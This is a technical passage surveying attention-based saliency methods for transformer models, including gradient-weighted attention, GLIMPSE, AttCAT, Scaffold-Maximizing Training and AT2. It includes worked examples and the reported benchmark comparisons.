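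The test supports using contribution weights to measure what passes through an attention step, which is only part of a word's importance. Zeroing a token's value vectors leaves the token's own vector in place, and the residual connection carries it to the next layer. Contribution weights also leave out the residual connection. Cunningham and Muça Cirone rank tokens within each layer and don't combine the layers into one explanation. Ranking across all layers at once made the results less stable, although contribution weights still did best in most cases.

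### Weighting attention by the gradient of an answer

The corrections so far measure what reaches a position, regardless of which answer it supports. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the transformer and so cannot explain each class separately. Gradients can explain a chosen class because they measure how a small change in each attention weight would affect that class's score.

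The basic method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and drops negative products. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, describe a version called Grad-SAM, by Barkan and colleagues (2021), which averages the result over all heads and layers:

M = (1/(L × H)) Σ_ℓ Σₕ A(ℓ,h) ⊙ max(0, ∂y/∂A(ℓ,h))

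Here y is the score of the chosen class before the final softmax. If y were exactly proportional to the attention weights, each product would be the part of y that comes from that weight. In a real model this is only an approximation.

The chain rule shows how this relates to the corrections above. Since A(h)[i, j] affects the model only through oᵢ,

A(h)[i, j] · ∂y/∂A(h)[i, j] = ⟨∂y/∂oᵢ, A(h)[i, j] · fₕ(xⱼ)⟩

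Like a contribution weight, this is a projection that depends on both the length and the direction of the value vector. But it projects onto the direction that raises the class score most quickly instead of onto the layer's output. The gradient also passes through every later step up to the classifier, including the feed-forward networks, which it approximates as linear for small changes.

Suppose each unit in the direction of "not" adds 2 to the score of "negative" and subtracts 2 from the score of "positive", and the comma's vector points the opposite way. For "negative", the products are 2 × 1 = 2 for "not" and 2 × −.4 = −.8 for the comma, so only "not" remains after we drop negative products. For "positive", the signs reverse and only the comma remains. The attention weights are .8 and .2 in both cases.

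Dropping negative products discards the evidence against the chosen class. It can also exaggerate a token's importance when the heads disagree about it. If a token's products are .3 in one head and −.3 in another, their mean is 0, but setting the negative one to 0 first gives a mean of .15. Another weakness is that the gradient treats each attention weight as if it could change alone, but the softmax makes the others in the row fall when one rises.

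Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combined this weighting with a way of tracing information through the layers. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, describes their rule as averaging the positive products over the heads and then accumulating them layer by layer. With E(ℓ) for the averaged matrix, and R starting as the identity matrix, the update from the first layer to the last is

R ← R + E(ℓ) R

This is the same as multiplying R by I + E(ℓ), so the rule resembles rollout but has no fixed residual share. If a row of E(ℓ) sums to .25, the residual connection's share is 1/1.25 = .8. However, that share depends on the scale of y. Explaining 2y instead of y would double E(ℓ) and lower the share to .67, even though y and 2y rank every input identically.

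AttCAT (Attentive Class Activation Tokens) keeps the negative values. Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, take the gradient with respect to each token's vector instead of the attention weights. If z(ℓ, i) is the vector of token i after layer ℓ, the score is

s(i) = Σ_ℓ (1/H) Σₕ α(ℓ, h, i) · ⟨∂y/∂z(ℓ, i), z(ℓ, i)⟩

where α is the token's attention weight. The published formula does not specify which row supplies α, so anyone who implements it has to choose. In "I do not like this movie", which BERT labels negative, AttCAT gives "not" .72 and "like" −.37, a distinction that non-negative scores cannot make.

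Qiang and colleagues compared methods by deleting increasing shares of the top-ranked words and averaging the fall in BERT's probability for its prediction. On IMDB reviews, the fall was .528 for AttCAT, .421 for an earlier, more complicated rule by Chefer and colleagues, .331 for rollout and .298 for raw attention. AttCAT was also ahead on four of the other five datasets. The exception was a duplicate-question recognition task, where raw attention scored .143 and AttCAT .139.

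They add the layers because multiplying them almost erased the scores in their example. But every last-layer score in that example rounds to zero at two decimals, as expected if the classifier reads only [CLS], because the other tokens' final vectors then don't affect y. Any product that includes those scores will be near zero, so the example is weak evidence against rollout with full attention matrices.

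### Weighting heads and layers for each input

GLIMPSE is for models that answer questions about images, and it adds head and layer weights to gradient-weighted attention. For each head, it calculates

support(ℓ,h) = Σ A(ℓ,h) ⊙ max(0, g(ℓ,h)) / Σ max(0, g(ℓ,h))

where g(ℓ,h) is the gradient of the generated token's score with respect to the attention weights, and the sums run over all entries. The ratio is an average of the head's attention weights, in which entries with larger positive gradients count for more. A head therefore has high support if it already attends to the places where more attention would raise the score.

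GLIMPSE divides each head's support by .5, then applies a softmax across the heads in a layer to get their coefficients. If a layer had two heads with support of .6 and .2, their coefficients would be .69 and .31. Since support lies between 0 and 1, no head's coefficient can be more than about 7.4 times another's in the same layer. GLIMPSE then multiplies each head's positive products by its coefficient, adds the results across heads and rescales each row to sum to 1, which gives a matrix E(ℓ).

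The layer weight α(ℓ) is proportional to the total size of the layer's gradients multiplied by exp(.2ℓ). The exponential factor is the same for every input and strongly favours late layers. In a deep model, the last 12 layers get 91 per cent of this factor's total. The layers then combine as

R ← R + (I + α(ℓ)E(ℓ)) R

The layer weights sum to 1 over the whole model, so each is small and products of them are smaller still. If every row of E(ℓ) sums to 1, at least 77 per cent of what R adds to the identity matrix comes from terms that each involve only one layer's attention. GLIMPSE is therefore closer to a weighted average of the layers than to rollout.

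Shen tested it on Qwen 2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, using questions for which people had marked the relevant parts of the image. Shen measured how many standard deviations the map's values in the most marked areas were above its overall mean, and how well the map's ranking correlated with that of the human marks. To test faithfulness, Shen deleted up to 30 per cent of the image patches, starting with the highest-scoring, and calculated the area under the curve of the model's confidence in its answer. The insertion test instead restores the patches to a blurred image.

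| Method | Value in marked areas | Rank correlation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, mean of layers | .485 | .015 | .723 | .249 |
| Rollout | −.082 | −.010 | .901 | .133 |
| Chefer and colleagues' rule, all layers | −.205 | −.153 | .896 | .194 |
| Chefer and colleagues' rule, last 12 layers | .591 | .171 | .719 | .321 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | .250 | .617 | .424 |

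GLIMPSE scored best on every measure, but its head weights contributed little to this. Replacing them with a plain average lowered the rank correlation only from .250 to .234. Removing the gradient from the layer weights lowered it to .213. Removing the preference for late layers, which is the same for every input, had the largest effect, lowering it to −.167.

GLIMPSE also gives more weight to answer words that the model was confident about and that relate to the question, whereas the other methods average all answer words equally. Without this weighting, its rank correlation was .182, close to the .171 of Chefer and colleagues' rule on the last 12 layers. Shen reports the settings that scored best, so they may do less well on other data.

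### What each method decides, and at what cost

The all-layer mean gives every head the same coefficient, while other methods learn coefficients from many examples and then keep them fixed. Gradient weighting calculates new weights for every input and answer, usually one per attention matrix entry rather than one per head. It needs no labels or training, but the weights for one text do not show which heads matter for the task in general.

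None of the corrections settles all four decisions on principle.

| Method | Query row | Heads | Layers | Scale of the scores | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based weights | Left open | Adds vectors, then measures length | Left open | Lengths, which need rescaling | One forward |
| GlobEnc | [CLS] | Same as above | Multiplies, with measured residual share | Lengths, which need rescaling | One forward |
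| ALTI | [CLS] or the masked word | Adds vectors, then measures distance | Multiplies, with measured residual share | Sums to 1 | One forward |
| Contribution weights | Left open; tests average over later positions | Compares each head with the layer's total output | Left open | Sums to 1, with negative values | One forward |
| Chefer and colleagues' rule | The position that produces the output | Plain mean of positive products | Accumulates products, all layers equal | Depends on the scale of the output | One forward, one backward |
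| AttCAT | Not specified | Plain mean | Plain sum | Positive and negative values | One forward, one backward |
| GLIMPSE | Weighted average over the answer | Weighted by gradient support | Weighted by gradients and a fixed preference for depth | Needs rescaling | One forward, one backward per generated token |

A method that needs only a forward pass can still use a lot of memory. In BERT-base, a separate vector for every pair of tokens in a 500-token text requires 500 × 500 × 768 = 192 million numbers per layer. Shorter texts need little memory or time. Modarressi and colleagues calculated all their maps for 256 film-review sentences in 5 seconds, whereas calculating gradients between every pair of vectors in neighbouring layers took about 2 hours.

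Explaining each output requires a separate backward pass. A three-class classifier needs three passes to explain every class, and GLIMPSE needs 200 for a 200-token answer.

### Newer comparisons

The evaluations of GlobEnc, ALTI and AttCAT date from 2022 and used BERT and related models. In 2025, Eggen and colleagues ran new tests on BERT, using two sentiment datasets and one dataset of news topics. Their tests mask tokens. Methods that use attention alone were clearly the weakest, and methods that multiply attention by its gradient did better. SHAP and a related method that calculates Shapley values directly from the model's predictions on masked texts did best overall. These two have an advantage in such tests because they also compute their scores by masking tokens.

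Eggen and colleagues found that one of the gradient-based methods performed about as well as SHAP once they accounted for uncertainty. They derive the method from game theory, but note that it reduces to the [CLS] row of M, up to a constant factor. Gradient-weighted attention averaged over all heads and layers is therefore a competitive way to explain a BERT classifier's predictions, and it takes one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many forward passes.

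None of these studies compares gradient-weighted attention with ALTI or contribution weights, so it is unclear whether it is better than either. Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with gradients of the input but not with gradient-weighted attention, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared contribution weights only with raw attention and length-based measures. For text generators, the contribution-weight tests are the most direct evidence that correcting attention helps, but they apply only within individual layers. Shen's results cover the whole model, but only for questions about images.

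## Learning head weights by teaching a student model

A method that learns one set of head coefficients for all texts has to choose the numbers c(ℓ,h) in the general weighted sum

s(j) = Σ_ℓ Σₕ c(ℓ,h) · A(ℓ,h)[r, j]

where r is the query row. Several fixed rules are special cases of this sum. The table applies them to the [CLS] rows of the "not good" example, where the coefficients are for heads a and b of layer 1, then heads a and b of layer 2.

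| Rule | General coefficients | In the example | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer mean | 1/H in the last layer, 0 elsewhere | 0, 0, .5, .5 | .10 | .50 |
| All-layer mean | 1/(L × H) everywhere | .25, .25, .25, .25 | .25 | .45 |
| Layer weights of .8 and .2 | w(ℓ)/H for each head of layer ℓ | .4, .4, .1, .1 | .34 | .42 |
| Single head | 1 for one head, 0 elsewhere | 1, 0, 0, 0 | .60 | .20 |

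Mylonas and colleagues mention studies that sum the heads' matrices instead of averaging them. Summing multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

### One weight per layer or one per head

A *layer weight* is a single weight shared by all the heads of a layer. BERT-base needs only 12 of them, compared with 144 head coefficients, so there is less to learn and less risk of fitting the accidents of a small sample. But layer weights cannot separate heads within a layer. With weights w₁ and w₂ for the two layers of the example, the scores are

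- "not": .4w₁ + .1w₂
- "good": .4w₁ + .5w₂

"Good" is ahead by .4w₂, which is never negative. The best that "not" can do is tie, when layer 2 has no weight at all. With separate head coefficients, "not" comes first whenever

.4·c(1,a) > .4·c(1,b) + .1·c(2,a) + .7·c(2,b)

Putting all the weight on head a of layer 1 satisfies this, with scores of .6 and .2. So does giving that head more than half the weight and dividing the rest equally among the other three.

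The limit also depends on the query row. If the explanation averages all the rows instead of using only the [CLS] row, layer 1 gives .47 to "not" and .40 to "good", and a weight above .75 on layer 1 is enough to put "not" first.

### Scalar mixing

The usual way to learn layer weights is *scalar mixing*, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations*. Their model, ELMo, is a language model built from recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Other models take its word vectors as input. Each word has one vector per layer, and scalar mixing combines them into one:

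v = γ Σ_ℓ w(ℓ) · x(ℓ), with w(ℓ) = exp(u(ℓ)) / Σₘ exp(u(m))

Here x(ℓ) is the word's vector in layer ℓ. The numbers u(ℓ) and the overall scale γ are learned together with the rest of the model for each task. With two layers, u = (0, 0) gives weights of .5 and .5, and u = (1.1, 0) gives .75 and .25. No finite values of u set a weight to exactly zero, so scalar mixing can approach but never exactly match a rule that uses only the last layer.

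Some researchers treat the trained weights as a measure of each layer's importance. *An analysis of observation length requirements for machine understanding of human behaviors* (2019), which estimates behaviour from speech, does this for the three layers of ELMo. The weights alone can mislead, because a layer's contribution also depends on the length of its vectors. If two layers have equal weights but vectors of lengths 2 and 10, the second layer contributes most of the result.

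The same formula can combine attention rows, and lengths are not a problem there because every row sums to 1. However, weights learned on vectors cannot replace weights learned on attention. Residual connections carry information upwards, so the vector in layer 12 may be useful because of something that attention added in layer 3. A high weight on that vector is therefore not evidence that attention in layer 12 matters.

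Methods that weight attention itself set the weights in other ways. Shen computes layer weights from the gradients for each input, without training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn to combine attention weights from different heads. *Learning to Explain* (2026) also keeps heads separate, but uses only those in BERT's last layer. It describes each token with 24 numbers, the attention the token receives from [CLS] and gives to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads, and learns to score tokens from them. It argues that averaging the heads, or using only one direction of attention, may discard useful information.

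### The student-teacher test

Learning head coefficients requires a measure of how good the resulting explanations are. One option is simulability. Pruthi and colleagues measure it with a teacher and a student model, without using people or altered texts.

The researchers first checked that good explanations help a student. They used film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justified the label. A BERT-base student trained on 600 reviews reached 75.5 per cent accuracy without the marks and 81.5 per cent with them. With 1,200 reviews, it reached 81.1 per cent without them and 84.0 per cent with them. As the researchers removed more marks at random, the student's accuracy fell, with a correlation of −.72.

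In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT-base model that classified film reviews with 93.5 per cent accuracy. Each explanation method selected the top 10 per cent of the tokens in a review. The researchers used these selections in two ways. The first, *attention regularisation*, is the penalty on the student's attention mentioned earlier. In the second, *multitask learning*, the student has to predict both the teacher's label and which tokens the method selected.

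With attention regularisation and 1,000 training reviews, a BERT-base student agreed with the teacher on 91.5 per cent of new reviews without explanations, 92.6 per cent with integrated gradients and 93.9 per cent with attention. An explanation that revealed the label by its position lowered agreement to 82.8 per cent, so an explanation can't easily score well on this test by leaking the label.

Attention might have an unfair advantage when the training method compares it with the student's own attention. The multitask results are a useful check because one of the students was a recurrent network with no attention mechanism. After training on 8,000 reviews, this student matched the teacher on 85.1 per cent of reviews when trained without explanations and 88.3 per cent when trained with attention-based ones. No other method did better with 8,000 reviews, but two did with 4,000.

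The choice of student still affects the ranking of explanation methods. Across all pairs of students and training methods, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was .52. Changing settings such as the batch size for one type of student made little difference, with an average τ of .95.

### How Scaffold-Maximizing Training works

Pruthi and colleagues use student models to compare finished explanation methods, while Fernandes and colleagues use them to improve one method, adjusting the teacher's head coefficients so that students learn better from its explanations. They call this Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), after scaffolding, the educational term for temporary support that helps a learner.

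The teacher doesn't change. Its explanation, E_T, is a weighted combination of the attention from all heads in all layers, and training adjusts one coefficient per head. The student has its own explanation, E_S, with its own learned head coefficients. Sparsemax turns the learned numbers into coefficients and can set many of them to exactly zero. SMaT averages over all rows instead of learning which row to read, and it combines the raw products from before the softmax rather than the attention weights.

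Training uses two loss functions. The *student loss* rewards the student for copying both the teacher's output and its explanation:

L_student = L_sim(S(x), T(x)) + β · L_expl(E_S(x), E_T(x))

S(x) and T(x) are the student's and teacher's outputs for text x. For classification, L_sim is the cross-entropy, which is low when the student gives a high probability to the teacher's label. For numerical outputs, it is the squared error. L_expl is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and β sets its importance. For attention-based explanations, β is 5.

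The *outer loss* judges the teacher's coefficients by how well a student trained on the explanations predicts the teacher on other texts:

L_outer = L_sim(S(x), T(x))

It contains no explanation term, because the student no longer receives explanations. L_sim replaces the percentage of matching labels, which doesn't change smoothly and so gives no useful gradient.

As an example of the student loss, suppose the teacher's scores for [CLS], "not" and "good" are (.2, .6, .2) and the student's are (.4, .1, .5). The divergence, measured from the teacher's distribution as Pruthi and colleagues do, is

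.2 ln(.2/.4) + .6 ln(.6/.1) + .2 ln(.2/.5) ≈ .75

This is multiplied by 5, so it adds about 3.8 to the loss. If the student already gives the teacher's label a probability of .9, the prediction term is about .1, and the explanation term makes up most of the loss the student is trained to reduce.

In principle, each change to the teacher's coefficients requires training a new student to the end and seeing how well it does. That would take far too long, so SMaT trains one student alongside the coefficients and never resets it. Each round has three steps:

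1. Update the student's parameters and its head coefficients by a single gradient step on the student loss.
2. From there, take a further trial step with the student's parameters. Calculate the outer loss after the trial step and adjust the teacher's head coefficients in the direction that would have lowered it.
3. Discard the trial step and begin the next round from the student of step 1.

Fernandes and colleagues found that the trial step made training more stable.

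The teacher's coefficients do not appear directly in the outer loss. They affect it only through the student's parameters, which the trial step moved partly in response to the explanation. If θ stands for the student's parameters before the trial step, θ̂ for those after it, η for the step size, and φₕ for the learned number behind the coefficient of head h, the chain rule gives

∂L_outer/∂φₕ = −ηβ · ⟨∇L_outer(θ̂), ∂/∂φₕ ∇L_expl(θ)⟩

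where both ∇ symbols stand for gradients with respect to the student's parameters. The number φₕ therefore goes up when more weight on head h would make imitating the explanation push the student in a direction that also improves its predictions. Suppose a student would predict the teacher better if one of its parameters were lower. If imitating head a's attention lowers that parameter and imitating head b's raises it, the update moves weight from b to a.

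A drawback of using a single step is that it could favor explanations that help immediately over ones that help only after long training.

Learning the explanations also carries a greater risk than comparing fixed ones that they will leak the label to the student. According to Fernandes and colleagues, this sometimes happened with an earlier method by Treviso and Martins (2020), which optimised simulability directly and learned to reveal the label by selecting only punctuation or common words. SMaT's student is tested without explanations, which removes the main benefit of leaking the label. The small number of coefficients also makes leaking harder, because the same set applies to every text and cannot change to signal a particular label.

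The paper does not specify which data split the experiments used for the outer loss. It defines this loss as an average over the test set, with the same symbol as for the data on which it measures simulability. However, the film-review data had a separate development split and the image data a validation split, so the experiments could have used those instead. If the researchers used the test set, the results for SMaT would be too favourable, because no other method had access to the teacher's outputs on that set. Even a separate split would give SMaT more examples of the teacher's behaviour than the students it competes with, and this advantage would be largest when the student's training set is small.

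### How well the students learned

Fernandes and colleagues tested SMaT in 2022 with the same tasks and students as for the last-layer and all-layer means. They also included explanations based on the norm (length) of each token's gradient, gradient × input, and integrated gradients. The table compares SMaT with the best of these fixed methods in each row, using the same units as before.

| Task | Training examples | No explanations | Best fixed method | SMaT |
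|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 500 | 81.72 | 84.83 (gradient × input) | 91.48 |
| | 1,000 | 83.44 | 85.72 (all-layer mean) | 92.56 |
| | 2,000 | 84.84 | 91.47 (last-layer mean) | 92.84 |
| Images | 2,250 | 81.16 | 82.53 (all-layer mean) | 83.09 |
| | 4,500 | 84.02 | 84.81 (all-layer mean) | 85.42 |
| | 9,000 | 85.20 | 85.92 (all-layer mean) | 85.96 |
| Translation quality | 2,100 | .746 | .812 (all-layer mean) | .816 |
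| | 4,200 | .772 | .854 (gradient norm) | .863 |
| | 8,400 | .789 | .864 (gradient norm) | .856 |

SMaT's gains were large on film reviews, where its students did as well with 500 reviews as students taught with the last-layer mean did with 2,000. On images, SMaT was ahead by about half a percentage point at the two smaller training set sizes and by almost nothing at the largest.

In the translation task, the gradient norm did better than SMaT at the largest size. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to chance in the selection of training examples, which may have included too many from some language pairs. The interquartile ranges of the two methods overlap at all three sizes, including the two where SMaT is ahead, so neither has a clear lead. In an earlier preprint that did not include the gradient norm, Fernandes and colleagues reported that SMaT beat every fixed method at every size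 in this task.

The all-layer mean is the most informative comparison, because SMaT starts from that rule and differs only in what it learns. On film reviews, learning the coefficients added 8.5, 6.8 and 2.8 percentage points as the training set grew. For translation, it added .004, .044 and .009 to the correlation. Learned coefficients never did worse than equal ones, but the gains ranged from large to negligible.

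The students learned alongside the coefficients, so the explanations they followed changed throughout training. Some of these gains could come from the changing explanations instead of the final coefficients, which are what a user would apply to new texts. Training new students with the final coefficients held fixed would separate the two effects.

### Agreement with people

Another test avoids that problem by using texts in which people have marked the evidence. Fernandes and colleagues used the teacher and learned coefficients from the film-review experiment with 1,000 examples to score reviews from another dataset. SMaT had an AUC of .73, compared with .68 for the all-layer mean. The best single layer and the best single head each had an AUC of .75, but identifying them requires the human marks.

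In the translation task, the marks show which words are wrong or led to an error. For words in the original sentence, SMaT had an AUC of .66, compared with .62 for the all-layer mean and .67 for the gradient norm. For words in the translation, its AUC was .60, barely above the all-layer mean's .59.

The gap between SMaT and the best head is probably wider than the paper's overall figures suggest. Those figures are .67 for the best head on the original and .66 on the translation. They match the averages in the preprint, but the published version has much higher scores for translation into Chinese. Averaging the published scores for the six language pairs gives about .70 and .68. The best layer's average also rises, from .65 to .67 for both the original and the translation. SMaT's averages don't change, so on translated words it is .08 behind the best head, which is chosen using labels.

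The images had no human annotations, so three volunteers ranked the explanations from four methods by how closely they resembled their own reasons. The volunteers did not know which method had produced each explanation. SMaT came first with a rating of 4.3, followed by the all-layer mean with 0.7, and both gradient-based methods had negative ratings. The volunteers were graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew, and three people are too few to establish a general preference.

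### Which heads received weight

Sparsemax gave weight to only a small subset of the heads. These active heads usually agreed better with human marks than the inactive ones. In the preprint's plot of the head weights, the colour scale runs to about .25 for film reviews, where the teacher had 48 heads, and to about .08 for the other two tasks, where it had 144. If the scales end near the largest weights, SMaT used at least four heads for film reviews and about a dozen or more for each of the other tasks.

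For images, some of the active heads were in the last layers. Fernandes and colleagues describe the relation between layer and weight in the translation task as the opposite, which suggests that more of the weight there was in earlier layers. They do not describe in words how the weight was distributed across layers for film reviews. They conclude that the pattern depends on the task, the dataset and the model.

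The experiments cannot separate these influences because each task used a different model: a small ELECTRA for film reviews, a vision transformer for images and the multilingual XLM-R for translation. One model might still need similar coefficients for two related tasks. But the opposite patterns are a good reason not to copy coefficients, or even a general preference for late layers, from one model and task to another.

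Fernandes and colleagues also combine the vectors from different layers by scalar mixing. If the teacher does this too, its output layer receives vectors directly from every layer, which weakens the main argument for explaining it with the last layer's attention. SMaT's advantage over the last-layer mean might therefore be smaller for an ordinary BERT classifier, whose output layer receives vectors only from the last layer. They report that SMaT also worked with other common ways of combining the vectors, but give no figures.

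The teacher may still use a head whose coefficient is zero. SMaT weights heads by how much they help the student learn, so a head that is essential to the teacher can get no weight if it attends to words the student would have attended to anyway. If two heads attend to the same words, one may receive all the weight and the other none.

### Learning the task instead of the teacher

A student can come to agree with its teacher by getting better at the task. Fernandes and colleagues' teacher was right on 91 per cent of the reviews used to test the students, so a student that always gave the correct label would match it on 91 per cent of them, even if it had learned nothing about how the teacher works. SMaT's students matched the teacher on 91.48 to 92.84 per cent. Explanations that simply highlighted words such as "dreadful" and "superb" could account for much of the gain in agreement, whether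 or not the teacher relied on those words.

The marks in Pruthi and colleagues' first experiment worked in this way. People made the marks, which didn't describe any model, but they still improved the students by up to 6 percentage points. A more direct test would report agreement separately for texts the teacher gets wrong, because a student that is good at the task tends to disagree with the teacher on those texts.

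Pruthi and colleagues' experiment with human students comes closest to such a test. They showed 30 crowdworkers 40 film reviews with the model's predictions and explanations, then asked them to guess its predictions for 20 more. The model was wrong on half of the reviews so that participants could not succeed by judging the reviews themselves. Average accuracy was 69 per cent with attention-based explanations and 75 per cent with randomly chosen words. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .14), though with about 10 people per group, only a large effect would have reached significance. Still, the study provides no evidence that attention's advantage for model students extends to people.

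Newer work on larger models raises similar doubts about lists of tokens. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) explained how versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini, another language model, then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

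| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token | −.3 | −1.1 | .6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Naming up to three tokens instead of one made little difference. Unlike in SMaT, the tokens and sentences came from altering the input, not from attention, and the predictor saw the explanation during the test instead of learning from thousands of explanations. A few isolated tokens also contain less information than a full saliency distribution. The results are therefore not direct evidence against learned head coefficients, but they suggest that adding up scores by sentence may make an explanation more useful to its reader.

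Hong and Roth also tested how much of the benefit was specific to the model by giving the predictor one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another's answers. Llama's reasoning added an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other models, compared with 24.0 when predicting Llama itself. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions that would help predict any competent model.

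## Learning head weights from deleted tokens or human annotations

SMaT evaluates head coefficients by how well a student model learns from the resulting explanations, so it can favor explanations that help the student learn the task rather than the teacher model's behavior. Two newer methods use more direct targets. Attribution with Attention (AT2) fits the coefficients to the changes in a model's output when parts of its input are removed. ExpNet is a small neural network trained to identify the words that people marked as reasons.

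### How AT2 sets the coefficients

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed AT2 in 2025 for models that generate text. It scores *sources*, which are parts of the input such as tokens, sentences or passages. For each head, it adds up the attention on the source's tokens and averages the total over the tokens of the answer:

a(ℓ,h,s) = (1/m) Σₜ Σ_{j in s} A(ℓ,h)[rₜ, j]

Here m is the number of answer tokens and rₜ is the position just before answer token t. AT2 then multiplies each head's average by a learned coefficient and adds the results:

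score(s) = Σ c(ℓ,h) · a(ℓ,h,s)

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so AT2 needs 1,024 coefficients for it.

To learn them, the researchers mask sources at random, each with a probability of one half, and record the probability that the model still gives to its original answer. Masking blocks all attention to a source in every layer and head. Let v(s) be 1 if source s is kept and 0 if it is masked. AT2 predicts the effect of the masking by adding up the scores of the sources that remain:

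f(v) = Σₛ v(s) · score(s)

A simple formula that stands in for a complicated model in this way is called a *surrogate model*. Its attention weights come from the complete text, so only v changes from one masked version to the next.

A sum of scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so AT2 compares it with the *logit* of the probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.4 to the logit, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.5. For a whole sentence, whose probability is usually tiny, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability.

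The loss for one text is the negative Pearson correlation, over its masked versions, between the predictions and the logits:

loss = −corr( f(v), logit p(answer | v) )

A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the values in the two lists, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line. Training minimises the average loss over many texts. The coefficients start out equal, so AT2, like SMaT, begins as the all-layer mean, and any difference from that mean comes from training.

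Cohen-Wang and colleagues train AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 masked versions of each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. After that, explaining a new answer requires no masking. Fitting a separate surrogate model to each text, with one free score per source and 32 masked versions per text, would reach the same 64,000 passes after 2,000 texts. AT2's training therefore saves compute only for someone who explains many answers or reuses existing coefficients. AT2's package page on PyPI has trained coefficients for several popular models, including Phi-4-mini.

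### A small example

The "not good" classifier is an example of what this training rewards. It outputs a label instead of a written answer, so only the [CLS] row matters. The table reuses three probabilities from the invented deletion test and adds a fourth, .3, for the text with both words masked.

| Words kept | Probability of "negative" | Logit | Prediction, all-layer mean | Prediction, head a of layer 1 |
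|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | .9 | 2.20 | .70 | .80 |
| Only "not" | .6 | .41 | .25 | .60 |
| Only "good" | .1 | −2.20 | .45 | .20 |
| Neither | .3 | −.85 | 0 | 0 |

The all-layer mean predicts that the classifier will be surer of "negative" with only "good" than with only "not", which is the wrong way round. Its correlation with the logits is .48. Other coefficients give these results:

| Rule | Score of "not" | Score of "good" | Correlation |
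|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer mean | .10 | .50 | .24 |
| All-layer mean | .25 | .45 | .48 |
| Equal scores, ignoring attention | .50 | .50 | .66 |
| Head a of layer 1 | .60 | .20 | .85 |
| Head a of layer 1, minus .2 times head b of layer 2 | .58 | .04 | .87 |

Training would therefore move weight to head a of layer 1 and make the coefficient of head b in layer 2 slightly negative. Giving every token the same score does better than either mean, because this classifier tends to give "negative" a higher probability when more of the text is present. A positive correlation is thus weak evidence for an explanation unless it is clearly higher than the correlation for uninformative scores.

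Masking "good" lowers the probability of "negative" from .9 to .6 when the text contains "not", but raises it from .1 to .3 when it doesn't. Summing the two words' scores gives "good" the same effect in both cases, so no pair of scores can exceed a correlation of .87 in this example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights capture only such first-order effects and miss interactions between tokens.

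They name another limitation in text generation. If a model gives "cat" a probability of .5 and "dog" .4, it probably attends to words relevant to both. The attention weights are the same whichever word it then writes, so AT2 cannot separate the reasons for "cat" from the reasons for "dog".

### Why the scores are not a distribution

AT2's coefficients can be negative and need not sum to 1. If the last coefficient in the example were −.3 instead of −.2, "good" would have a score of −.04. In AT2, a negative score predicts that the word makes the answer less likely, which a saliency distribution cannot represent.

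The loss also does not determine the scale of the scores. Doubling every coefficient doubles every prediction but does not change the correlation. The scores therefore have no unit, and a score of .3 does not mean a fall of .3 in the logit. Because the loss treats each text separately, a score of .3 in one text need not mean as much as .3 in another.

Even with equal coefficients that sum to 1, the sources' scores would usually sum to less than 1, because some of the attention goes to the question, formatting tokens and the part of the answer the model has already written. These are often not among the sources.

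*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes a network that takes a weighted mean of its heads' scores for each translated word, then applies a softmax over the words of the original sentence to produce a distribution. Its training target is an attribution map from another explanation method, and its loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which requires distributions. AT2's target is a list of logits, so its scores don't need to form a distribution.

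### Tests on Llama, Phi and DeepSeek

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on two kinds of explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the sources were parts of a supplied text, such as a news article to summarise or passages for answering a question. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the sources included parts of that reasoning. The researchers used 400 examples from each of six datasets and explained each sentence of an answer separately.

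One measure was the top-k drop with k = 5. The other was the test with random deletions, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). It is the Spearman rank correlation between the answer's actual probabilities and the sums of the remaining sources' scores. LDS is close to AT2's own training target, which gives AT2 an advantage over methods without training.

AT2 consistently beat two baselines: the average attention over all heads and layers, and the size of the gradient for each source. It performed about as well as separate surrogate models that used many masked versions of each text. The paper reports these comparisons, including the breakdown by dataset, only as charts, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the exact margins between them.

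Average attention did especially badly on Phi. In one example, Phi read a report of an American football game and correctly answered that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. A head in layer 19 had high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of that player's three field goals, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. The average over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 and a separate surrogate model using 256 masked versions both gave high scores to tokens related to the field goals.

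Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that average attention explains some models well and others very poorly. The all-layer mean failed on Phi, so its success on one model does not justify using it on the next. The weights of Phi's heads did contain useful information, but averaging had diluted it.

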